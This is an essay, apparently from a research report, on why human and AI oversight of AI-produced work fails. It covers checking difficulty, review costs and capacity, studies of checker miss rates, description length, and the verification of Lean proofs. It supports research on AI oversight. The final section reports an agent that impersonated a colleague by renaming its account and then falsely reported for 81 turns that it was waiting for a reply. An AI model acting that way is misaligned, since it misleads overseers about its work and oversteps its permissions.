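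Research plans, business strategies and large programs all have many acceptable versions and no feature as easy to check as the last digit of a number. They also take a long time to complete, so a forecaster who used completion time would expect them to be hard to oversee. But the difficulty comes from the complicated boundary between acceptable and unacceptable versions rather than from their length, and a short strategy memo can have the same problem.

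### Different obstacles behind the same gap

Checking can be hard for largely unrelated reasons. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that some tasks are unsafe to verify. Giving an AI real power would show whether it behaves well with it, but if it doesn't, the test itself causes the damage. The table lists this obstacle and five others.

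| Why checking is hard | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The result takes time to appear | A five-year business strategy | Predictions that come due earlier |
| A full check is expensive | Every factual claim in a long report | More money, or a check of a sample |
| Trying it out is dangerous | An AI's behaviour when it has real power | Partial tests in a safe setting |
| The claim covers every case | A program without security holes | A proof, or a simpler design |
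| The checker needs the producer's knowledge | A specialist question in biology | Another specialist |
| Nobody has said what counts as good | A fridge for someone else's kitchen | Asking what they want from it |

A single time ratio can't distinguish these obstacles, even though they affect the miss rate in different ways. An evaluator with enough money can look up every claim in the report and will then miss few errors. The same money would pay for a longer security check, but the evaluator still wouldn't know whether a vulnerability remained. Waiting partly solves the problem with the business strategy but doesn't help with the fridge.

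Removing one obstacle can also create another. Some tools can prove that a program meets its specification, but someone first has to write down exactly what the program should do, which can take as much work as writing the program. The evaluator then has to check that the specification is right.

### Measurements on AI checkers

Most measurements of the gap come from AI models that check AI answers. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems. For a given level of solving ability, the checkers were more accurate on school and competition maths, sudokus and logic puzzles than on general knowledge, common sense, specialist science and multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Filtering answers also brought larger gains on the first group of tasks.

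Lu and colleagues explain the difference much as Wei does. A checker can use a shortcut on a sudoku, but recognising the right answer to a factual question takes about the same knowledge as giving it. Freivalds' algorithm is a well-known shortcut for checking a matrix product, although Lu and colleagues say there is none. It multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers and compares the results. A checker that doesn't think to use it has to redo the multiplication, so in practice the gap depends on which methods the checker knows.

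How much filtering helps also depends on whose answers the checker is judging. It helped least when models checked their own answers, somewhat more when they checked answers from the same family (a developer's series of related models), and most when they checked other families. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong answer the more it resembled what they would have written. Training in step-by-step reasoning made models better at solving problems and at checking other families, but reduced what they gained from checking their own answers. This may partly be because they had already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and in 1% to 2% of those from two older families.

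Which model wrote an answer can greatly affect whether a checker catches its errors. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-72B check maths solutions to the same set of problems. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The log-odds of detection differ by 2.3. On the steeper of the two invented curves used earlier to explain the regression test, making a task about 200 times as long has the same effect.

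Zhou and colleagues examined the solutions to find the cause. Weak models made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. People had trouble spotting errors from models trained to win human approval for much the same reason, although nobody had trained the strong models in Zhou's study to get past the checker.

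In their reasoning, the checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared the two answers, so they didn't benefit from any gap in difficulty between solving and checking. As the problems got harder, their own solutions were more often wrong, and they rejected correct work as a result. On hard problems, 39% of wrong rejections involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. Using a more capable checker helped a lot on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard maths problems accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

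### Checking proofs and facts

In these experiments, a solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied proofs and other competition solutions in which every step must be correct in *Hard2Verify*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from maths olympiads and similar contests. Human experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions and judged 58% of the steps correct. Pandit and colleagues then compared the judgements of 29 AI checkers with those of the experts.

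The weaker checkers accepted almost every step. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones. Seed-OSS-36B, another checker, accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one value. Giving a checker more time to reason helped, but taking a majority vote among many of its quick verdicts did not.

Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models check its own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly, and they take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But the comparison doesn't correct for guessing. If eight of ten steps are wrong, the model scores 20% as a solver, while checking by coin toss would score 50% on average. The marking rules also help the checker. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as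 wrong, so noticing one mistake can be enough to judge several steps correctly. Some of the gap may be real, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

The experts, however, took at least ten times as long to check a solution carefully as Gemini 2.5 Pro took to write one. They spent over 500 hours on marking, or about two and a half hours per solution, including repeated reviews, and they had official solutions to refer to. Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most 15 minutes to write a solution.

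Davidson and colleagues studied this gap for simple facts, where it resembles the difference between recognising a name and recalling it. They trained eight small models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise each fact before they could state it, and when training moved on to other material, they lost the ability to state it sooner than the ability to recognise it. With enough exposure, the gap usually closed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash followed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They did worst on lottery numbers, which people write about least.

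When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A checker like this could have a large accuracy gap on average and still miss most out-of-date answers.

Davidson and colleagues also note that the score depends on which wrong answers the checker sees. A checker can reject "Banana" as the capital of France more easily than "London". Zhou and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale when they compared errors by weak and strong models. The accuracy gap and the filtering gain therefore depend on the source of the errors as well as the task, and both measures can change when a new AI starts doing the task.

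### What is known about people

None of these four experiments measured human mistakes. The experts who marked the proofs supplied the ground truth, so any error they made would count against the AI checkers. Human checkers also differ from AI checkers in ways that could matter. They get tired and work to deadlines, and they may not try to solve the problem before judging an answer.

If the results on model families mean that checkers are worst at catching errors that resemble their own, people might catch errors that every AI misses, because people reason differently from AI models. But developers train models on human approval, which favours answers that people find convincing, and no experiment has compared the size of the two effects.

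Earlier experiments give some support to the idea that the gap predicts when people miss errors, though they compare only a few kinds of question. In a study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, people marking AI answers rarely accepted wrong ones on easy sums and many of the anagrams, but did so more often on the other questions. Anagrams are much harder to solve than to check, while the geography and science questions depend on knowledge, like the tasks on which Lu and colleagues found small gains.

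Recchia and colleagues come closest to measuring an accuracy gap in people. On their two-choice questions, accuracy was only about one percentage point higher when people had GPT-4's answer to check, although just ten people worked without it. Guessing gives 50% with or without the answer, so the comparison needs no correction for guessing.

A proper test would have the same people solve some problems and check AI answers to others, across many kinds of work and with the same time limit. Researchers could then see whether kinds of work with a larger gap have a lower miss rate. As with the other measures, they would also need to test the prediction on a newer AI's errors. The time ratio has an advantage here because a team can estimate it before collecting any AI answers, by timing people as they do and check each other's work.

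## The time, cost and delay of checking

Whether oversight works depends on how much time, money and delay checking itself involves, and on how much of each the evaluator can accept. A task that takes ten years to do and one year to check has a large generation-verification gap, but a reviewer with a week still can't check it. The same reviewer can check a ten-minute calculation by redoing it, even though it may have no gap at all.

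### A budget for each check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this comparison into a formula:

checking cost = w × t ÷ S

Someone checks the task only if this cost is below a budget, B. The symbols mean the following:

- w is the checker's wage, here in dollars per hour.
- t is the feedback delay, the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for a mistake that stops a program from running and years for an investment in a new company.
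- S is the checker's expertise, which comes from having done similar work. Experts can often foresee an outcome, so a higher S shortens the effective delay.
- B is the most that the organisation using the AI will pay to check the task.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI changes the settings on a factory machine, and that any fault shows up in the products after 20 hours. A junior engineer with an S of 1 earns $40 an hour, so the check costs $800 (40 × 20 ÷ 1). A senior engineer with an S of 4 earns $100 an hour, so the check costs $500. If the budget is $600, only the senior engineer can do the check. If senior engineers become scarce and their wage rises to $200 an hour, their check costs $1,000 and neither engineer can do it within the budget.

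Catalini and colleagues expect the same thing to happen in specialised fields, where experts' wages can rise faster than the time their expertise saves. If the factory had to compensate customers for faults, it might raise its budget to $900, and the junior engineer could then do the check. Where harm is hard to trace to whoever caused it, budgets stay low, and using AI work unchecked can be more profitable than checking it.

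The formula is too simple to predict oversight failure by itself. It includes the checker's wage for the whole delay, because Catalini and colleagues treat the checker as responsible until the result is known. That assumption fits a partner in an investment firm better than a reviewer who reads for an hour and moves on. The formula also leaves out the amount of material, so under it a long report costs no more to check than a single claim. And it counts a task as either checked or unchecked, so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

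### Delays that money can't shorten

Expertise can't shorten every delay, although in the formula enough of it can make any delay as short as you like. An expert can forecast the outcome of a five-year plan, but the forecast may be wrong, and nobody can observe the actual outcome before the five years are up, however much the expert is paid. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives the example of drug discovery, where an AI that designed a perfect drug in seconds would still have to wait years for the clinical trials.

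Evaluators can still catch some errors early, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a plan that breaks the law. For other errors they have to rely on early signs, which Catalini and colleagues warn are easy to fake. An AI that advises a company can learn to improve the quarterly figures and write persuasively while the strategy slowly fails. Catalini and colleagues include corporate strategy, economic policy and venture capital among the tasks with this problem.

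A long delay also lets unverified work pile up. If a company follows 100 pieces of AI advice a year and the result of each takes three years to appear, about 300 are awaiting a result at any time. With ten times as much advice, 3,000 are waiting, and hiring more reviewers doesn't make the results arrive sooner.

Forecasters have the same problem, because they need those results to calculate a miss rate. By the time anyone could have checked three-year advice from GPT-4 against what happened, far more capable models had replaced it, so its miss rate would already have been out of date.

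### More output than people can check

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the capacity problem as an inequality. Full review is possible only if the number of outputs times the time needed per review is no more than the reviewer time available. Ten accountants with 1,500 hours each can spend three hours on each of 5,000 tax returns. If AI triples the number of returns, the accountants can either spend one hour on each or keep to three hours and leave two thirds unread.

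A model by Catalini and colleagues predicts that people will check a shrinking share of what AI produces, unless better tools or training let them check more per hour. They argue that the supply of AI work grows with computing power, while checking depends on people's hours and on expertise that they acquire slowly. Automation may even reduce that expertise, because AI takes over the routine work that junior staff used to learn from.

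Liang models how the effort of checking grows with the size of a task. The model treats a task as a series of decisions and assumes that each one adds a little human effort for explaining what is wanted, checking the result and correcting it. Better AI reduces the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the task. In the simulation, checking takes 0.05 units of effort per decision with ordinary AI agents and 0.02 with the most capable ones. If people gave the most capable agents tasks ten times as long, checking would take four times as much effort as before. The simulation can't confirm that real checking grows in proportion to the task, because Liang assumed it. With an automatic test or a computer-checked proof, human effort would no longer grow that way.

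*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double each engineer's output of code changes with AI. The number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

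The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. So people seem to have done as much careful reviewing as before and approved the rest with little checking. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers only undo a change when someone has noticed a problem, so this doesn't show that reviewers missed few errors.

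Other organisations are also rationing human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found fewer human comments per thousand lines of code in public AI research projects as signs of automation increased. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that has automatically reviewed more than 535,000 low-risk changes, partly to leave reviewers more time for riskier ones.

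### When AI does the checking

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to cut the cost of checking can create false confidence, because a checker with the same weaknesses as the AI that did the work will approve its mistakes. The share of work counted as checked then stays high while more errors get through.

To measure how often a model repeats its own mistakes, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks from banking, law and consulting ten times each and compared the values it gave, such as a figure in a report. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time, so a team that treated agreement as proof would have accepted those errors.

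Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can usefully check its own work if it consults evidence. They had the same model trace disputed values to the source files and look for reasons to doubt the agreed ones. After the model revised its work, its average score on five sets of office and coding tasks was 6.4 points higher than for a single attempt. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gain was 6.2 points. This checking seems worthwhile, but the gain is far too small to make human review unnecessary.

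### Measured checking times

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, provides the broadest measurements of human checking time. On a subset of 220 tasks, professionals estimated that doing the work took an average of 404 minutes, at a cost of $361. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's version, as recorded by OpenAI's software, at a cost of $86. Checking was therefore nearly four times as fast as doing the work, but an expert could check only about four outputs in a working day.

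Review time limits how much time AI can save. GPT-5 needed only a few minutes per task, but *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that reviewing every output would cap the speed-up at 3.6 times even if GPT-5 never made a mistake. But the 109 minutes don't show how long a reliable check takes, because the experts were choosing between a model's work and a person's, and nobody had established which errors they should have found.

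Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, recorded both checking time and mistakes. They gave 162 members of the public 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, about 30% of them wrong. One group checked the answers against the whole article, and another against three passages selected by a search program. A third group saw only an explanation from a second AI that had been told to justify the answer. The miss rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

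| What participants saw | Average time per answer | Miss rate | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 45.8 s | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 19% | 16% |
| An AI's explanation | 25.4 s | 60% | 2% |

People with the passages were faster than those with the whole article because they spent less time searching. They didn't miss more errors, but they rejected more correct answers. People with the AI's explanation were faster still because it gave them a reason to stop looking, and they missed most of the errors. The times cover only correct judgements, so they don't show how long people spent on the errors they missed. The whole article also seemed better for checking longer answers, such as lists and summaries, where a few passages may leave out something important.

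Specialised tools can make checking both faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who hadn't responded. With an AI assistant that cited the documents, they were about 26% faster and their accuracy improved by 6%.

Longer reviews can find more problems, but it isn't always clear that the problems are real. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers of AI-made video adverts took a median of 4.1 minutes with an AI's list of suspected faults and 2.9 minutes without it. Those with the list marked the product as wrong in far more scenes. Extra time alone didn't explain this, since unaided reviews of at least 4.1 minutes marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority of reviewers who had the list. However, reviewers accepted 75%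 of the AI's findings about products, and a blind check supported only 46% of them, so some of the extra marks were probably false alarms.

Research on patent examiners, cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, provides better evidence that cutting review time does harm. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Their greater experience should have made them better at the job, so the lost time is a plausible cause. On the other hand, *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) cites older experiments in which more formal code reviews took longer without finding more defects, and the reviewers' expertise mattered most.

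### Time spent and time needed

All of these figures record how long people spent checking, which may be much less than a reliable check needs. Evaluators usually stop when the work looks right to them, so they stop sooner when an error is well hidden. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent about half as long on the silent defects they missed as on those they recognised. A forecaster who treated recorded time as the time needed for a check would have counted the missed defects among those that are quick to check.

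People sometimes skip the check that would reveal an error. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers. One said a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code, where the AI had found a problem that, if real, made the paper's core data wrong. Another said reading code would take too long to do regularly.

Lijo's model shows how far the two times can diverge. It assumes that an evaluator searches steadily, so that the chance of missing an error shrinks with every minute:

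miss rate = e^(−V ÷ κ)

V is the number of minutes spent checking, κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, and e is about 2.718. The evaluator stops when another minute of checking would cost more than it is likely to save. That point depends on how often they believe the AI is wrong. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a caught error takes 10 minutes to repair, and a missed one costs 600 minutes later on. This gives the following results:

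| AI's true error rate | Error rate the evaluator believes | Time spent | Miss rate | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 min | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 min | 85% | 8.5% |
| 2% | 2% | 4.3 min | 42% | 0.8% |

The errors are equally hard to find in every row. Reducing the miss rate to 30% would always take 6 minutes, and reducing it to 1% would take 23. The evaluator in the second row trusts the AI too much, finishes in under a minute and misses most errors. The evaluator in the last row judges the AI's reliability correctly but still misses more than the evaluator in the first row, because long checks are less worthwhile when the AI is better. The miss rate can therefore rise as AI improves, even if its errors are no harder to find and evaluators behave sensibly.

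Lijo tested how trust affects an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each of a series of short financial briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer that the writer's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used a single model with explicit instructions about costs, and people may not react as strongly.

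The model probably overstates the benefit of long checks, because it assumes that reviewers eventually find every error. If a reviewer's usual checks cannot reveal half of the errors, the miss rate will stay at 50% or more however long the review lasts. The people who researched GPT-4's answers for 20 minutes and became more confident in the wrong ones seem to have relied on checks that could not reveal those errors.

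Checking time also depends on more than how often the AI is right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

None of these studies ran the experiment required to measure the time needed. Researchers would randomly assign evaluators to check outputs with known errors for, say, 5, 20 or 80 minutes, and would have them use the full time. The time needed would be the shortest time at which the miss rate fell below the stated limit, and oversight would fail wherever evaluators had less time than that. If the miss rate levelled off above the limit, more time wouldn't help, and evaluators would need a different kind of check. For advice that takes years to prove right or wrong, researchers would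 have to wait for the results or restrict the test to errors that experts can already recognise.

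## Description length and other measures of size

Measuring how much time a reliable check takes requires an experiment, but a computer can count a program's lines without one. A longer output has more places where something can be wrong, so we might expect people to miss more errors in it. Length alone can mislead, though, because a thousand nearly identical lines take little more effort to check than one. Description length is meant to measure how much an object contains after repetition is removed.

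### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, in a fixed programming language. A text that repeats "ab" half a million times has a million characters, but a program of about twenty characters can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs to produce all the possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand of these records has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Switching to another programming language changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, which matters mainly for short objects.

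No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every object. If one could, a second program could use it to search all possible texts, shortest first, and print the first one with a complexity above a million characters. The second program might be only a few thousand characters long, but it would describe a text whose shortest description is over a million characters, which is a contradiction. Compression software such as zip gives an upper limit on an object's complexity, since the compressed file and the program that unpacks it together describe it. But it can't show that no shorter description exists.

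Minimum description length is a practical version. Instead of searching all programs, it compares a limited set of models by this sum:

total length = length of the model + length of the data, given the model

An outcome with probability p under the model takes −log2(p) bits to encode, so more probable outcomes take fewer bits. In an invented example, an accountant has approved 900 of 1,000 numbered expense claims and rejected 100. The accountant wants to send the verdicts, in as few bits as possible, to a colleague who already has the claims.

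| Description | Model | Verdicts, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit for each verdict | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "One claim in ten is rejected" | 10 | 469 | 479 |
| "Claims over $500 are rejected", with a list of five exceptions | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| The same rule, with an extra clause to explain each exception | 210 | 0 | 210 |

The rule with a list of exceptions is the shortest description. The last description fits every verdict, but its extra clauses add more bits than they save, which is how the method penalises overly elaborate explanations. The method also singles out the five claims that the rule doesn't explain, since each adds 10 bits. An exception adds the same length whether the accountant made a mistake or was right about an unusual claim.

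### Four lengths in one task

Description length can refer to at least four things in the same task. For the plumber's tax return, they are:

- The task statement. "Prepare this plumber's tax return" is five words.
- The output, which is a form of a few pages.
- The rule that judges the output. This includes the relevant tax law and the facts about the plumber's year.
- A model's code for the data, meaning the number of bits that a model trained on other people's returns needs to encode this one. An ordinary return has a short code.

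If the plumber leaves out the cash job, the return becomes wrong. It also gets a line shorter and may look more like other plumbers' returns, so two of the four lengths can fall.

The length of the judging rule seems the most relevant to oversight, because for many fuzzy tasks, nobody can write the rule down. But a very long rule can still be easy to apply. People recognise a picture of a bus, for example, without being able to state the rule they use. The short rule "The program must never crash" is very hard to apply, because it requires working out what the program does in every possible situation.

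In 1988, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed logical depth as a measure of this kind of work. An object's logical depth is roughly the time its shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it.

| Object | Shortest description | Time to unfold it |
|---|---|---|
| "ab" half a million times | Short | Short |
| A million coin tosses | Long | Short |
| The best move in each of a million chess positions, listed in a standard order | Short | Far too long for any computer |

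The program for the chess table needs only the rules of the game and an instruction to try every continuation. Depth is closer than length to what people usually mean by difficulty, but it measures the work of producing an object, which may be much greater than the work of checking it. For example, a list of the prime factors of a million enormous numbers is probably deep, but a computer can check it by multiplying the factors.

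Depth can't be applied to the evaluator's verdict either, because a short program can print "accept" at once whether or not that verdict is right. The measure that matters for oversight is again the checking time, which is how long the fastest reliable method takes to get from the output to the right verdict. Checking time can't be worked out from description length.

### Long strings and short programs

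The same string can be easy or hard to check depending on what an AI claims about it, so description length alone doesn't determine the difficulty of checking. If an AI's task is to copy a record of a million coin tosses, its output is about as complex as a record of that size can be, but a computer can compare it with the original in a fraction of a second. If the AI instead claims that the tosses contain no pattern, no general method can confirm this, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable.

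A program can be hard to judge even when it fits on one line. For example, one short program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds 1, and repeats until the result is 1. Whether it stops for every starting number is known as the Collatz problem, which mathematicians have been unable to solve for decades. Running the program on a million numbers wouldn't settle the question, since it might run forever on the next one.

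Short outputs can also contain simple errors that are easy to overlook. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. This version looks right but is false, because it covers the "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would probably notice. Lean itself accepts the two lines as properly formed, and the error would show up only when someone tried to prove the statement.

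### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a striking example of a long output that was quick to check. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

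Software did nearly all of this checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the full proof took up 61.6 gigabytes when exported as data, and that the fastest checking program accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and a more general form of it. The first version was therefore more than 200 times longer than necessary, and nobody knows how much shorter the proof could get. A forecaster who used line counts to predict how hard the proof was to check would have cut the estimate by the same factor within a week.

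The number of lines didn't even determine how long the computers took to check the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check of the 76,000-line version that took five hours because it used six checking programs, including Lean's own checkers, which can use only one processor thread at a time.

People still had to check that the theorem was the right one and that they could trust the software. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes up one line of Mathlib. It is the claim that every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of ½, apart from the known ones at the negative even numbers. The line is correct only if the library defines the zeta function correctly. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described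 both the definition and the statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

Xena's post mentions that Lean had recently had the kind of bug that can let a false proof through. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore relied on several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound. All of them ran on the exported data, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.

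The human part of the work was small because the statement used only definitions already in Mathlib. Xena describes cases where people have much more to check. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code, not counting any proof. The company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions.

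According to the post, the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a reasonable argument, because a slip in a definition often makes a theorem false, as the zero did with Fermat's. But a slip can also turn a hard theorem into an easier one that is true and can be proved. People can also mistake a proof of one result for a proof of another. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers announced a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proved one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the code had passed could easily have assumed that it proved the conjecture.

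For computer-checked work, the useful measure is the length of the part people still have to judge. That part was 5,600 lines for the classification and one line, plus definitions that experts already trusted, for the Riemann hypothesis. Most ordinary software has no formal statement of what it should do, so people may have to judge the whole program.

Length still matters to mathematicians who want to understand the proof. Rubinstein's draft guide to the part about the zeta function, written with help from three AI systems, is 265 pages long and leaves thirteen steps unproved. Producing an explanation that people can follow will take much longer than the day it took to reach a correct verdict on the proof.

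### Length and difficulty in test questions

Researchers have compared measures of length with other measures of difficulty on questions that have known answers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used seven measures on four collections of questions, which ranged from primary school science to college science and trivia. Not every collection had every measure. The measures were:

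- the school or college level of the question
- an expert's rating of its difficulty
- the kind of thinking it requires, from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument
- the number of words in the question
- the number of characters in the answer
- the number of reasoning steps
- a version of minimum description length.

For the last measure, Hase and colleagues trained four language models, each with about seven billion parameters, on between 5 and 900 examples and recorded the average probability they assigned to the right answer. A high probability corresponds to a short code. Despite its name, the measure shows how hard a question is for small models, and calculating it requires knowing the right answer.

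A larger model did worse on harder questions by nearly every measure, so these measures do track difficulty to some extent. But Hase and colleagues describe the correlations between the measures as "fairly low", so a team that sent specialists the longest questions would pick quite different ones from a team that sent the questions experts rated hardest.

They mainly wanted to know whether training a model on easy questions prepares it for hard ones. They compared its scores on hard questions after training on easy examples, after training on hard examples and with no examples:

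share of the gap recovered = (easy − none) ÷ (hard − none)

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap. For Llama-2-70B, an older model, this share was between 70% and 100% on every measure of human difficulty. The evidence is much stronger for some collections of questions than for others. The estimate was 96%, give or take 10 percentage points, for school science sorted by grade, but 72%, give or take 93 points, for trivia sorted by reasoning steps, so easy examples may not have helped with the trivia at all. Easy examples also seemed to help less when the difference in difficulty was very large. On college science questions, the share recovered was 74% after eighth-grade examples and 57% after third-grade ones.

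Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, returned to the question with a measure of difficulty that involves no human judgement. They took the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six collections and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was. Then they compared these estimates with the older measures. The correlations include these:

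| Measure | Collection | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Competition maths | 0.56 |
| Answer length | Questions from many academic subjects | −0.28 |
| Reasoning steps | School maths word problems | 0.49 |
| Reasoning steps | Competition maths | −0.08 |
| Question length | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 0.42 |

Longer answers went with harder questions in competition maths but with easier ones across academic subjects, so a rule based on length that worked in one field could mislead in another. Even the highest figure is well below the threshold of about 0.71 that Nguyen and Fithian require before they call a measure predictive. School grade did little better. For the models, the hardest tenth of one collection included a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving.

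Kordi and colleagues then sorted each collection into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The models gained most on groups of similar difficulty. The gains shrank as the difference grew, and some models ended up worse than before training. The disagreement with Hase and colleagues may come partly from how each study measured difficulty, since many questions that people consider hard are easy for models. The two studies also used different models and training methods, which could explain some of the disagreement.

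Both studies are about training models on answers to easy questions, which people can reliably provide. If this were enough to teach a model to answer hard questions, developers would need fewer human judgments on hard work. Neither study had people look for errors, so neither measured how often people miss them. A model trained this way would still get some hard questions wrong, and someone would still have to catch those errors.

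### Size and the errors people catch

Software engineers have long advised keeping code changes small so that reviewers can cope with them. The best-known figures come from a 2006 analysis by the software company SmartBear of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines in larger changes, and SmartBear recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time.

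The advice may well be right, but the number of defects found per thousand lines depends on how many defects the code contains as well as on the share that reviewers catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers find 3 of the 4 bugs in a 100-line change and 6 of the 8 bugs in a 1,000-line change. They find 30 bugs per thousand lines in the small change and only 6 in the large one, yet they miss a quarter of the bugs both times. This could easily happen if large changes contain a lot of routine code and small ones are often repairs to tricky code. To test whether reviewers really catch a smaller share of bugs in large changes, researchers would have to put the same bug into changes of different sizes and see how often reviewers caught it.

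In *Looks Fine to Me*, people's success at fixing silent defects varied widely between functions of about the same size. But the functions were all short, so the experiment doesn't show whether people miss more errors in a change of several thousand lines.

Like completion time, size probably matters most when reviewers have a fixed amount of time. Splitting a large change into ten small ones makes each review shorter but doesn't reduce the total reading. It can also make some errors harder to see. If one part stores prices in dollars and another reads them as cents, each may look right to someone who reviews it separately.

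### The length of an agent's run

When an AI agent does the work, evaluators may have to check what it did as well as what it produced. The record of a run can be very long, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists several ways to measure it: the number of steps, tool calls, tokens (pieces of text that a model processes), agents, sessions and changes to outside systems, and the time taken.

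These measures can differ widely for the same run. In one example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, and a step count would mostly have measured the waiting. Only two actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and those were the ones an evaluator needed to see.

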